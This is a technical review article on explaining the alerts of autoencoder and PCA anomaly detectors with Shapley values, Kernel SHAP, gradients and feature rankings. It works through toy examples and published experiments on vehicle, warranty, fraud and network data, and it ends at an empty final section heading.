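# Explaining the alerts of autoencoder-based anomaly detectors with SHAP, gradients and feature rankings

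## How an autoencoder flags an anomaly and what an explanation can mean

Anomaly detection looks for data points that do not fit the usual pattern, such as a fraudulent entry in a company's books, a failing pump in a water plant or an attack in network traffic. Records of normal operation are plentiful in these settings, while anomalies are few and new ones may not resemble earlier ones. Many detectors therefore learn only what normal data look like. A common choice is the autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and rebuilds it from the compressed form. If the rebuilt version differs greatly from the original, the detector raises an alert. A human reviewer then has to find out what is wrong, but the alert is a single number that does not show which part of the data is at fault. Since the late 2010s researchers have tried to identify that part with SHAP, which divides a model's output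 among its inputs, with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, and with plain rankings of features. How often these methods name the right feature depends partly on how the right feature is defined.

### From readings to an alarm

A feature is one of the numbers that make up a data point, such as the reading of one sensor. An autoencoder has two parts, usually neural networks. The encoder turns the features into a smaller set of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the features from that set. Engineers train both together on wholly or mostly normal data until the reconstructed values are close to the originals. The smaller set cannot represent every possible input accurately, so the model has to rely on regularities in normal data, such as two sensors whose readings rise and fall together. If a data point breaks such a regularity, the autoencoder should reconstruct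 it poorly.

The detector then squares the difference between each feature and its rebuilt version to get that feature's reconstruction error, and sums these errors to get the anomaly score. In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) write the score as e(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖², where f is the encoder and g is the decoder. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector issues an alarm.

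Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear case of an autoencoder. It finds the few directions along which normal data vary most and reconstructs each point by projecting it onto them. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same projection when trained to its optimum.

Suppose two thermometers hang in one room, each reading in degrees above the room's usual temperature. Normal readings are nearly equal, so PCA with a single direction reconstructs both as their average. If the readings are 5 and 1, it reconstructs them as 3 and 3. Each thermometer then has a squared reconstruction error of 4, and the anomaly score is their sum, 8. In general, the score is (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

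The same toy detector also misses some anomalies. It reconstructs readings of 100 and 100 exactly, so their score is 0. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that PCA and linear autoencoders always reconstruct some points perfectly, arbitrarily far from all normal data. They found the same behaviour in nonlinear autoencoders on tabular and image data. Explanations start from an alert, so they don't help with anomalies the detector misses.

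Autoencoder variants differ in what they compress and what they score. A variational autoencoder maps each input to a probability distribution instead of a single compressed point, and its score is sometimes a bound on the probability of the data. A recurrent autoencoder reads a window of successive measurements, so its score depends on w × d numbers for w time steps and d sensors. Some detectors forecast the next reading and score the forecast error, and the same explanation methods apply to them.

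### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

An attribution is a number for each input feature that states its share in, or influence on, a model's output. The best-known recipe comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how the players in a cooperative game might divide a joint gain, and for a detector the features take the place of the players and the anomaly score takes the place of the gain. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the score when only the features in the subset S are "present". The Shapley value of feature i is

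φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that do not contain i. The second bracket is the jump in the score when feature i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect over every order in which the features could arrive. The values of all features sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full score and the score with nothing present. A feature that never changes the score gets zero.

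A trained autoencoder needs a number in every input, so an absent feature is replaced by a reference value. If that value is 0 for both thermometers, the score is 0 with neither present, 12.5 with only the first (readings 5 and 0), 0.5 with only the second (readings 0 and 1), and 8 with both. The first thermometer raises the score by 12.5 if it is added first and by 7.5 if it is added second, an average of 10. The second raises it by 0.5 if added first and lowers it by 4.5 if added second, an average of −2. The two averages sum to 8, the score with both present. The second thermometer's average is negative because its reading of 1 is closer to the first thermometer's 5 than the reference value of 0 is.

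For thirty features, the Shapley formula runs over more than a billion subsets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It samples subsets of the features, builds an input for each in which the remaining features carry reference values, and runs the model on it. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features are present, with one coefficient per feature. A subset of size s gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where n is the number of features and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one gets seventy times the weight of a subset of five. The fit must exactly match the model's outputs with no features present and with all present. Lundberg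 and Lee proved that under these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values, but sampling makes them estimates. For the thermometers, the regression approximates 12.5 and 0.5 with two coefficients that must sum to 8, and the closest fit is 10 and −2, each off by 2.5.

In practice the reference values come from a background set, a sample of data over which the method averages. Takeishi and Kawahara, for example, condensed their training data into eight cluster centres. The attributions then add up to the difference between the point's score and the average score of the background set. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) uses a model small enough to enumerate every subset, and states that its three attributions are amounts of reconstruction error, not probabilities.

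Filling in absent features without regard to the ones that remain assumes that the features are independent, but an autoencoder detects anomalies by using the dependencies between them.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient attribution scores a feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Unlike Kernel SHAP, it needs access to the model's internals. At readings of 5 and 1, the anomaly score rises by 4 per degree on the first thermometer and falls by 4 per degree on the second. A saliency map usually shows absolute values, so it shows 4 for both. These values correctly describe how sensitive the score is to small changes, but they do not divide the score of 8 between the two thermometers.

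A plain gradient can also miss an influential feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input alone raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference point x′ and follows the straight line to the actual input x:

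IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A feature's integrated gradient is its average gradient along the path from the reference point to the input, multiplied by the change in the feature. From (0, 0) to (5, 1), the gradient for the first thermometer grows from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so its integrated gradient is 2 × 5 = 10. For the second thermometer, the result is −2 × 1 = −2. Integrated gradients always sum to the difference in output between the input and the reference point, which is 8 here.

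Integrated gradients match the Shapley values here because the score is quadratic. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change to x₁, whereas the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

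### Three questions behind one alert

A reviewer who asks why an alert came up may want to know which features the autoencoder rebuilt badly. Sorting the features by their own reconstruction error, which gives the raw-error ranking, answers this exactly and needs no special method. But the decoder rebuilds every feature from a compressed form that depends on all the inputs, so a fault in one feature can also raise the errors of normal features. This is called smearing. In the thermometer example, each thermometer has an error of 4 even if only one is broken.

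Which inputs drive the score is a separate question. Shapley values and gradients both address it, but they define "drive" differently. Such an attribution is faithful if it reflects what moves the model's output, even if the model has learned the wrong pattern.

The reviewer mostly wants localization, the name of the feature that was really faulty or manipulated. The two thermometers show why an explanation may not provide it. Readings of 5 and 1 could mean that the room is at its usual temperature and the first thermometer is broken, or that a heater has warmed the room by 5 degrees and the second thermometer is stuck at 1. The detector receives the same input in both cases, so every score, gradient and Shapley value is the same. The reference value of 0 favoured the first possibility. A reference value of 5 for both thermometers, which the detector scores as equally normal, changes the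 Shapley values to 0 and 8.

Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge about the room. Takeishi and Kawahara acknowledge that rigorous localization requires a causal or physical model of the system, which few users have, and they treat attributions as a way to get partial clues without one. In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) use a small calculation to show what such a model adds. Let X influence Y through Y = X + noise, with X and the noise each having a standard deviation of 1. If X is 2 and the noise is 1, then Y is 3, about 2.1 of its own standard deviations from the mean, which makes Y more extreme than X. But given X, the value of Y is not unusual, because noise of 1 or more occurs about 16 percent of the time. X contributed more to the outlier, but reaching that conclusion requires knowing that X acts on Y. Their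 method takes the full graph of influences as given, and *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) also works from a causal structure. An autoencoder learns which features go together, but that does not establish which feature acts on another.

The same confusion occurs with real equipment. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, describe an office ventilation unit whose temperature sensor failed intermittently. The abnormal reading was the airflow, which was far above its set value. They have the algorithm describe the symptoms and leave the diagnosis to the technician. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, call mistaking a symptom for the cause the "symptom-as-cause" trap.

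Measuring localization requires knowing the true cause of an anomaly, and the surest way to know it is to create it. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, cutting off disks, isolating servers and killing processes in cloud storage clusters to build a benchmark of 215 time series with 171 metrics each. Their labels mark only the metrics of the components they attacked, but a server failure disturbs metrics across the entire system, so a ranking that correctly lists the disturbed metrics can still score badly.

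### Why methods made for classifiers need adapting

Much of the early work on attribution concerned classifiers. An image classifier has an output for "dog", and the explanation divides that one number among the pixels. An autoencoder has no class label and outputs as many numbers as it takes in, so someone has to decide which number to explain.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, describe two options. One is to run Kernel SHAP separately on each rebuilt feature that has a large error. The other is to append a layer that computes the errors and sums them into a single output. Gradient methods can also use a single error value, and *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) computes its gradients from the mean squared reconstruction error. The first option explains how the model computed a rebuilt value.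 The first thermometer's rebuilt value of 3 is half of 5 plus half of 1, so with reference values of 0 its attributions are 2.5 and 0.5. The second option explains the alarm, and its attributions are 10 and −2.

The input also affects the error in two ways, since it passes through the network and is then compared with the network's output. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, tested what happens when an explanation method ignores the input's direct effect through the comparison. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, to an autoencoder for accounting fraud. The explanations scored 65.3 out of 100 for agreement with auditors' labels when the comparison input was held constant and 88.0 when it was not.

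The flagged point lies outside the training data, and the altered copies that an explanation method makes of it may also lie outside. Painting over a dog in a picture with the average colour removes the dog. When Tritscher and colleagues did the same to a bent wire in a picture of wire mesh, they created a new anomaly, a blank patch that no normal mesh has. Integrated gradients also need a reference point. For an image classifier, a black image often works because the output there is close to zero. For a detector, a score near zero only means that the point looks normal, and many points do. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) treats this dependence on a reference point as a major limit on the method's practical use for anomalies. Sipple and Youssef choose the nearest of a set of typical normal points. For the thermometers, the nearest normal pair is 3 and 3, and integrated gradients from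 there give 4 to each.

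## PCA on vehicle data: when the largest error sits on the wrong feature

Engineers in chemical plants had to explain the alerts of PCA detectors long before SHAP existed. Since the early 1990s they have compared live measurements with PCA models of normal operation, but an alert shows only that the total reconstruction error is too high. Miller, Swanson and Heckler (1998), in *Contribution plots*, called the difficulty of tracing such a summary number to the source of the problem the "missing link" in multivariate quality control. Their remedy was the contribution plot, a bar chart with one bar for each measured variable. For the reconstruction error, each bar shows the variable's own error, so the plot displays the raw-error ranking. The version in the SAS software manual *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* keeps the sign of the error, so an engineer can see whether a reading was above or below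 its reconstructed value.

Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, documented smearing in these plots. They took two temperatures and a pressure, all highly correlated, from an industrial batch process and fitted a two-component PCA model to 45 normal batches. They then simulated a batch in which one temperature and the pressure jump halfway through while the other temperature follows its normal course exactly. The unaffected temperature had large errors too. Errors even appeared in the first half of the batch, before the jump, because the model compresses the whole batch into two numbers and rebuilds every time point from them. Recomputing the errors moment by moment, as if the batch were still running, removed those early errors but not the ones on the unaffected temperature. Westerhuis and colleagues advised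 engineers to compare each error with its usual size in normal batches, and to check a suspected variable's readings against its normal course.

### Two features on a line

PCA can assign the largest error to the wrong feature, as an example with two features shows. Suppose normal data lie on the line x₁ = 2·x₂, so (2, 1) and (−4, −2) are both normal. Feature 1 then jumps from 0 to 2 while feature 2 stays at 0, giving the point (2, 0). PCA with one component reconstructs this as the nearest point on the line, (1.6, 0.8). The errors are 0.4 and −0.8, and their squares, 0.16 and 0.64, add up to an anomaly score of 0.8. Feature 2 accounts for 80 percent of the score even though its value did not change.

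The shortest path from a point to this line is perpendicular to it and changes x₂ by twice as much as x₁. Every point off the line therefore has the same 20 to 80 split of squared error between features 1 and 2, so the raw-error ranking always puts feature 2 first, whichever feature is at fault and however large the fault is.

Engineers usually rescale each feature to the same variance before they apply PCA. With two features, this turns the line into x₁ = x₂, and the errors always tie, as they did for the thermometers. With three or more features, the errors can differ even after rescaling. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) includes an example with three variables and two retained components, which leaves a single direction for the error. The same variable can then have the largest error no matter which one is faulty.

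The gradient gives the same ranking. In the example the anomaly score is (x₁ − 2x₂)²/5, and at (2, 0) it rises by 0.8 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1.6 per unit of x₂. These are exactly twice the signed differences of 0.4 and −0.8. The identity holds for every PCA model. Let C̃ be the matrix that removes from a point x the part PCA can reproduce, so that C̃x is the vector of signed differences. The score is then

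e(x) = ‖C̃x‖² = xᵀC̃x, and its gradient is ∇e(x) = 2C̃x,

a result that Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ABIGX*, use in their analysis of fault explanations. A small change in an input also moves the rebuilt point, but only along the line, at right angles to the difference, and to first order this leaves the distance unchanged. A saliency map of a PCA detector therefore repeats any mistake in the raw-error ranking. Integrated gradients do no better if they start from the nearest normal point, because Zhuo and colleagues proved that they then equal the squared errors.

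In a neural autoencoder the rebuilt point can move in other directions, so the gradient and squared-error rankings can differ. Zhuo and colleagues tested both on an autoencoder for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. They used 14 types of fault and took the root variables for each from the plant's documentation and earlier studies. They scored how well each ranking separated the root variables from the rest using the area under the ROC curve, which averages 0.5 for a random order. The gradient scored 0.470 and the squared error 0.326, so neither was a usable guide to the root variables.

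### Correcting one feature at a time

Alcala and Qin proposed a different measure, the reconstruction-based contribution. It is the amount by which the anomaly score falls if one feature takes whatever value lowers the score most while all the others stay as they are. For PCA it has a simple form:

RBCᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / c̃ᵢᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value and c̃ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of C̃, the share of a change in feature i that PCA fails to reproduce in that feature. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that PCA follows some features more closely than others. In the example the two entries are 0.2 and 0.8, so the contributions are 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 and 0.64/0.8 = 0.8.

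The tie makes sense because nothing in the PCA model favours correcting one feature over the other. Moving feature 1 back to 0 gives the normal point (0, 0), and moving feature 2 up to 1 gives the normal point (2, 1).

With more features, the method can rank the faulty feature alone in first place rather than tied with another. Alcala and Qin proved that if one feature deviates by f and all others are at their means, no other feature has a larger contribution than the faulty one. The faulty feature j gets c̃ⱼⱼf² and any other feature i gets c̃ᵢⱼ²f²/c̃ᵢᵢ, which cannot be larger because c̃ᵢᵢc̃ⱼⱼ ≥ c̃ᵢⱼ² for any matrix of this kind. The squared errors have no such guarantee, even when the fault is very large.

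Real readings are never all at their means, so Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults of random size, each in one of six variables that depend on three hidden factors. The reconstruction error detected 78.4 percent of the faults. Among those, the faulty variable had the largest squared error in 78.3 percent of cases and the largest reconstruction-based contribution in 90.9 percent. These rates rose to 95.3 and 97.9 percent when they computed contributions to a combined index that also measures how far the point lies from the mean along the directions PCA keeps. The reconstruction error therefore leaves out some evidence about a fault, which lies in the part of the data that PCA reproduces well.

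The guarantee covers only single faults. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, pointed out that correcting a healthy feature relies on the remaining features, including the faulty one, so smearing persists. It tends to be worst between features that are strongly correlated in normal data. In their simulation, two of six sensors shifted by the same amount, and the squared errors identified the right sensors in at most 7 percent of cases, whatever the size of the shift. Ranking the sensors without PCA, by how many standard deviations each was from its own mean, did better than all three types of contribution they tested. For single faults, the reconstruction-based contribution beat this simple ranking only when the fault was small. They advised detecting faults with PCA and then locating them by looking at each variable separately,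 unless the components have a clear physical meaning.

That advice works for the point (2, 0), where only feature 1 differs from its mean. It fails for the thermometers if a heater has warmed the room and the second thermometer is stuck, because the working thermometer then deviates more from its mean. Later methods extend the idea of correcting features to neural networks. One of them, ARCANA, searches for a small set of corrections that together reduce an autoencoder's error. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies it to heating equipment.

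### Shapley values of the PCA error

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tried to get around smearing by dividing the total error among the features by their Shapley values. The value function, which gives the score when only the features in a subset S are present, is

v(S) = (1/d) · E[ e(x) | x_S ],

where d is the number of features and the average runs over the values that the absent features could take given the present ones, x_S. The same PCA model serves for every subset. Takeishi also considered training a new PCA model for each subset, but this would mean fitting and storing a great many models, and it is unclear how many components a model of two or three features should have.

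The phrase "given the present ones" separates this rule from Kernel SHAP, which usually fills in absent features as if they were independent of the rest. On the line x₁ = 2·x₂, independent draws could combine the 2 from one normal point with the −1 from another. The resulting pair, (2, −1), has an error of 3.2, four times that of the faulty point, although both values are ordinary. Under Takeishi's rule, a present value of 2 for feature 1 implies a value near 1 for feature 2, and the error stays near zero. (Each feature alone is compatible with the line, so the Shapley values for the example point tie, as the reconstruction-based contributions do.)

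To find the values that absent features would take, Takeishi used the probabilistic form of PCA. It treats the data as draws from a multivariate normal distribution with covariance C = WWᵀ + σ²I, where W contains the principal directions and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the data centred on zero and A standing for the absent features, their distribution given the present ones is also normal, with

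mean m = C_AS C_SS⁻¹ x_S and covariance V = C_AA − C_AS C_SS⁻¹ C_SA.

The subscripts denote blocks of C, so C_AS contains the covariances between absent and present features. The reconstruction error is quadratic, so its average depends only on m and V. This average is the error at the point with the absent features set to m, plus a term for the remaining uncertainty that depends on which features are absent but not on the readings. The value function is therefore exact under the model and requires no background set.

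Takeishi approximates the sum over subsets by a Monte Carlo procedure:

1. Draw a random order of all the features.
2. Compute v for the features that come before feature i in that order.
3. Add feature i, compute v again and record the difference.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the differences.

Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to compute them all, but one of the other datasets in the paper has 166 features.

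### The vehicle experiment

Takeishi planted errors in real data so that the wrong feature was known in advance. The Journal of Statistics Education's *2004 New Car and Truck Data* lists 428 vehicles with 11 numeric features: retail price, dealer cost, engine size, number of cylinders, horsepower, city and highway fuel economy, weight, wheelbase, length and width. These features are strongly related, since heavy cars tend to have large engines and use more fuel. After removing 41 vehicles with missing values, Takeishi trained PCA with eight components on the first 300 and kept the last 87 for testing. Each trial set one feature of one test car to that feature's highest value in the test set, giving 957 trials across the 11 features and 87 cars. A second round used the lowest value instead.

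In one trial, the altered feature was highway fuel economy, which had both the largest squared error and the largest Shapley value. In another, the altered feature was weight, which had the largest Shapley value, but the largest squared error was on engine size, an unaltered feature. The table gives Hits@n, the share of trials in which the altered feature ranked among the first n, for n = 1 and n = 3. The bottom row gives the expected result of ranking the features at random.

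| Ranking by | Maximum, Hits@1 | Maximum, Hits@3 | Minimum, Hits@1 | Minimum, Hits@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 31.6% | 60.5% | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Shapley value | 48.4% | 80.1% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 27.3% |

In the 957 trials with maximum values, Shapley values ranked the altered feature first about 160 more times than squared errors did. They still ranked a normal feature first in more than half of the trials. A reviewer who checks the top three features would find the altered one in four out of five trials with maximum values and seven out of ten with minimum values.

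Some of the misses come from the design of the trials. For every feature, at least one car already had the highest value, so at least 11 trials changed nothing. Takeishi describes no alarm threshold for these trials, whereas Alcala and Qin counted only the faults their detector had found. Trials with changes too small to raise an alert may therefore lower the rates of both methods. All the trials share one PCA model and the same 87 cars, so the 957 results are far from independent.

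Other misses may come from the value function. Suppose a small car's weight is set to the maximum. If weight is present and engine size is absent, the model fills in a large engine to match. When the car's real, small engine is added, the error jumps, and the method attributes the increase to engine size. Takeishi and Kawahara later made a related criticism, that a distribution learned from normal data predicts the absent features poorly when one of the present features is anomalous. They also objected that the method works only for probabilistic PCA.

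The experiment does not include a comparison with the simple ranking that Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommended, which orders features by how far each is from its own mean. That ranking would be a strong baseline, because a feature at its maximum or minimum is usually far from its mean.

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, made a similar comparison in theory, using the negative logarithm of the probability density of normal data as the anomaly score instead of a PCA error. For each sensor, they compared a threshold test on its Shapley value with one on the score of its reading alone. If the sensors are independent, the two tests are identical, so calculating Shapley values has no benefit. If two sensors are correlated and only the second is faulty, the Shapley test can falsely flag the first with a probability that approaches one as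 the fault grows, while the single-reading test rarely does. This happens because the first sensor's Shapley value averages how unusual its reading is by itself and how unusual it is given the second sensor's reading, and the latter grows with the second sensor's fault.

The result applies to separate yes-or-no decisions about each sensor. A reviewer who only compares the two Shapley values would still pick the faulty sensor, because with two features their difference equals the difference between the two single-reading scores. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, repeated the analysis with an optimal classifier that also uses knowledge of what the fault looks like. They proved that, for a constant shift in one of two very strongly correlated sensors, the Shapley test makes fewer errors than the single-reading test if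 the correlation is positive and more if it is negative.

### Ten datasets without known causes

Takeishi also applied the method to ten public datasets on which PCA detects anomalies well, including mammography records, radar returns and satellite images. The datasets label which points are anomalous but not which features made them anomalous, so Takeishi could not compute hit rates. Takeishi instead measured how closely each feature's squared errors and Shapley values correlated across the test points. The median correlation over the features ranged from 0.756 for the forest cover data to 0.984 for the radar returns, and exceeded 0.9 in four datasets. Among the anomalous points alone, the lowest median was 0.657, for the wine data.

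This correlation is calculated for one feature across many points, so even when it is high, the two methods can rank the features differently at the one point a reviewer is checking. For example, engine size could have errors and Shapley values that rise and fall together from car to car, but still rank first by error and third by Shapley value on the car that raised the alert.

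## Car warranty claims: explaining an autoencoder with Kernel SHAP

Car manufacturers have to check warranty claims for fraud and mistakes. At one large manufacturer, experts relied on reports based on fixed rules until Antwarg and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the claims. It found irregular claims that the existing process had missed, but each claim had 1,000 features, and the experts would not accept the alerts without reasons. Takeishi had divided a PCA model's total error among the features, whereas Antwarg and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to explain why an autoencoder rebuilt particular features badly.

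### From a large error to the inputs behind it

The method has four steps:

1. Sort the features by reconstruction error and keep the top ones that together make up a chosen share of the total. Antwarg and colleagues settled on 80 percent for the warranty claims by trial and error.
2. For each of these features, run Kernel SHAP with the rebuilt value as the output. The attributions estimate how far each of the other inputs moved the rebuilt value from its average over the background set.
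3. Compare the rebuilt value with the real one. An input contributes to the anomaly if it pushed the rebuilt value away from the real value, and offsets the anomaly if it pushed the rebuilt value towards it.
4. List the strongest contributing and offsetting inputs beside each badly rebuilt feature.

The third step depends only on signs. If the real value is higher than the rebuilt one, inputs with negative attributions contribute to the anomaly and those with positive attributions offset it. If the real value is lower, the roles reverse. A larger share in the first step adds features to explain and increases the running time.

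Antwarg and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented database of drug prescriptions, in which a detector looks for drug abuse. A 30-year-old man with no other illnesses has received a large amount of painkillers after a car accident. Three of the record's ten features have large errors, and the reviewer sees a table like this one, with values on the autoencoder's own scale:

| Badly rebuilt feature | Real value | Rebuilt value | Contributing inputs | Offsetting inputs |
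|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amount | 1.0 | 0.01 | Time since last prescription, age, medical background | Event (car accident) |
| Days from prescription to purchase | 0 | 0.8 | Feature 7 (unnamed), event | Time since last prescription, medical background, drug amount |
| Doctor's name | 0.84 | 0.45 | Time since last prescription, medical background, event | Feature 7, drug amount, days to purchase |

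In the original, contributing inputs are red and offsetting ones blue, with darker shades for larger attributions, and each input's actual value appears beside it. In the first row, the patient is young and healthy and had a prescription five days earlier, so the autoencoder predicted a much smaller amount. The accident raised the prediction slightly and may also be a good reason for the prescription. An input can offset one error and contribute to another, as the accident does here, so the colours don't show which parts of the record are suspicious.

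### What SHAP adds to the raw errors

The first column of the table lists the features with the highest raw errors. SHAP supplies the inputs shown beside them, which indicate what the autoencoder predicted and why.

Antwarg and colleagues also tried running Kernel SHAP on the total error. In most cases, the features with the highest SHAP values also had the largest errors, though they don't report how often. They took this agreement as a reason to trust SHAP and continued with the per-feature method because it gives experts more information.

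The agreement is also a reason not to use SHAP on the total error. The raw errors are available as soon as the autoencoder has run, while Kernel SHAP has to run it on many altered copies of the record. If both methods pick the same features, the extra computation adds little. The agreement also doesn't show that those features are the anomalous ones, because smearing can put the largest error on a normal feature.

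PCA shows when the two rankings should agree. Suppose that every feature has an average of zero and that the background set also averages zero and contains only points that PCA rebuilds exactly. The exact Shapley value of feature i for the total error, with absent features filled in from the background set, is then

φᵢ = xᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ),

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. The squared error is (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)². The two are nearly equal if PCA rebuilds an unusual value as an ordinary one, so that x̂ᵢ is close to zero. They differ if a feature is itself ordinary but a fault elsewhere has pulled its rebuilt value away. At the point (2, 0) in the earlier example, where normal data satisfy x₁ = 2·x₂ and only feature 1 has changed, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.64, but the Shapley values are 0.8 and 0. SHAP on the total error picks the changed feature here, and the raw errors do not.

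The cases where the rankings disagree are therefore the ones that matter, but Antwarg and colleagues do not report which ranking was right in them. Takeishi thought Kernel SHAP's assumption that features are independent might be a problem for their method.

The per-feature method can also recover from smearing, though less directly. At (2, 0), feature 2 accounts for 80 percent of the error, so it alone reaches the share of the error that Antwarg and colleagues chose. Its rebuilt value is 0.4·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ = 0.8, all of which comes from feature 1. The table would therefore list feature 2, which is healthy, in the first column and feature 1, which is faulty, among the contributing inputs. A reviewer would see both names but couldn't tell from the table which one is at fault. The prescription is ambiguous in the same way, since either the drug amount or the date entered for the last prescription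 could be wrong.

### Autoencoders with known relations

To check the explanations against a known answer, Antwarg and colleagues generated a million records with six features. The first four were random numbers between 0 and 1, the fifth was the sum of the first two, and the sixth was the sum of the third and fourth. In 5,000 records they replaced the fifth or sixth feature with a random number between 0 and 1.

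They then set the weights of small autoencoders by hand. For the relation X₅ = X₁ + X₂, one network rebuilt X₅ as X₁ + X₂, another rebuilt X₁ as X₅ − X₂, and a third rebuilt X₂ as X₅ − X₁. Each network copied its other inputs. If X₅ is wrong, the first network's error appears on X₅, and SHAP should list X₁ and X₂ as the inputs that explain it. The second network's error appears on X₁, and SHAP should list X₅ and X₂. The expected answer in every case was the full set of X₁, X₂ and X₅.

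The method returned the expected set of features for all but seven of the 5,000 anomalies. The other seven sets each lacked one feature, and all seven were correct after the researchers enlarged the background set. The method probably omitted these features because their values were close to the background average. In a simple sum, an input's Shapley value is its distance from that average, so an input close to it gets a value near zero.

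A harder version used 22 yes-or-no features. One was the logical AND of two others, one was the logical OR of two others, and 16 had no relation to the rest. This time the autoencoder learned its weights from the data. Antwarg and colleagues altered 15,000 records, and the method returned the expected set for all of them.

Both experiments show that the method finds the inputs a reconstructed value depends on, but neither measures localization. In two of the three hand-built networks, the error appeared on an unaltered feature, and the answer still counted as correct because the set included the altered one.

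### LIME, noise and replaced values

On real data, where the right answer was unknown, Antwarg and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes altered copies of a data point, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. Tritscher and colleagues write the fit as a search for the coefficients w and constant b that minimize

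L(m, w, b, X′, πₓ) + Ω(w),

where L measures how poorly the linear model matches the detector m on the altered copies X′, πₓ is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. Kernel SHAP drops the penalty and uses weights that depend only on how many features are present.

The comparison used two datasets. One held 284,807 credit card transactions, including 492 frauds, and the other held simulated network connections from KDD Cup 1999, including 2,203 attacks of one type. In each round the researchers picked a feature, overwrote it with random values, and trained an autoencoder on the normal records. They then explained the anomalies twice, once with SHAP and once with LIME as the second step of their method. Each explanation was a single list that put each badly reconstructed feature just before the inputs that explained it. Since the overwritten feature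 carried no information, a good explanation should leave it out or put it near the end.

SHAP ranked the noise feature significantly lower than LIME did on both datasets, for every share of the error and every rule for choosing inputs that the researchers tried. But an autoencoder can hardly compress random noise, so the noise feature probably had a large error and could enter either list that way. The test shows that SHAP adds less noise than LIME, but it doesn't measure how often either method names the right feature or compare them with a ranking by raw error.

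Antwarg and colleagues also tested whether changing the features named in an explanation makes a record look more normal. For 400 anomalies from each dataset, they replaced features with either the dataset average or the autoencoder's reconstructed value. They changed only the feature with the largest error, then the sets chosen with SHAP or LIME, then a random set. The table gives the mean anomaly score, which was 0.0252 for the card data and 0.0005 for the network data before any change.

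| Features replaced | Card data, average | Card data, rebuilt value | Network data, average | Network data, rebuilt value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| SHAP set | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| LIME set | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Random set | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

The SHAP set has the lowest score in every column, and Antwarg and colleagues concluded that it reduced the score significantly more than the LIME and random sets did. The margins are less impressive. On the card data, the SHAP set lowered the score by 31 percent and the random set by 28 percent. The LIME set never beat the random set, so beating LIME is weak evidence for SHAP. Replacing only the feature with the largest error lowered the score by 22 percent, but the comparison is uneven because the other sets contain several features.

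On the network data, replacing features with their averages raised the score for every set of features, including the set SHAP chose. An average value may not fit the rest of the record, so it can create a new anomaly, as the blank patch did in the picture of wire mesh. The test also measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model, not whether it locates the anomalous features.

### What the warranty experts said

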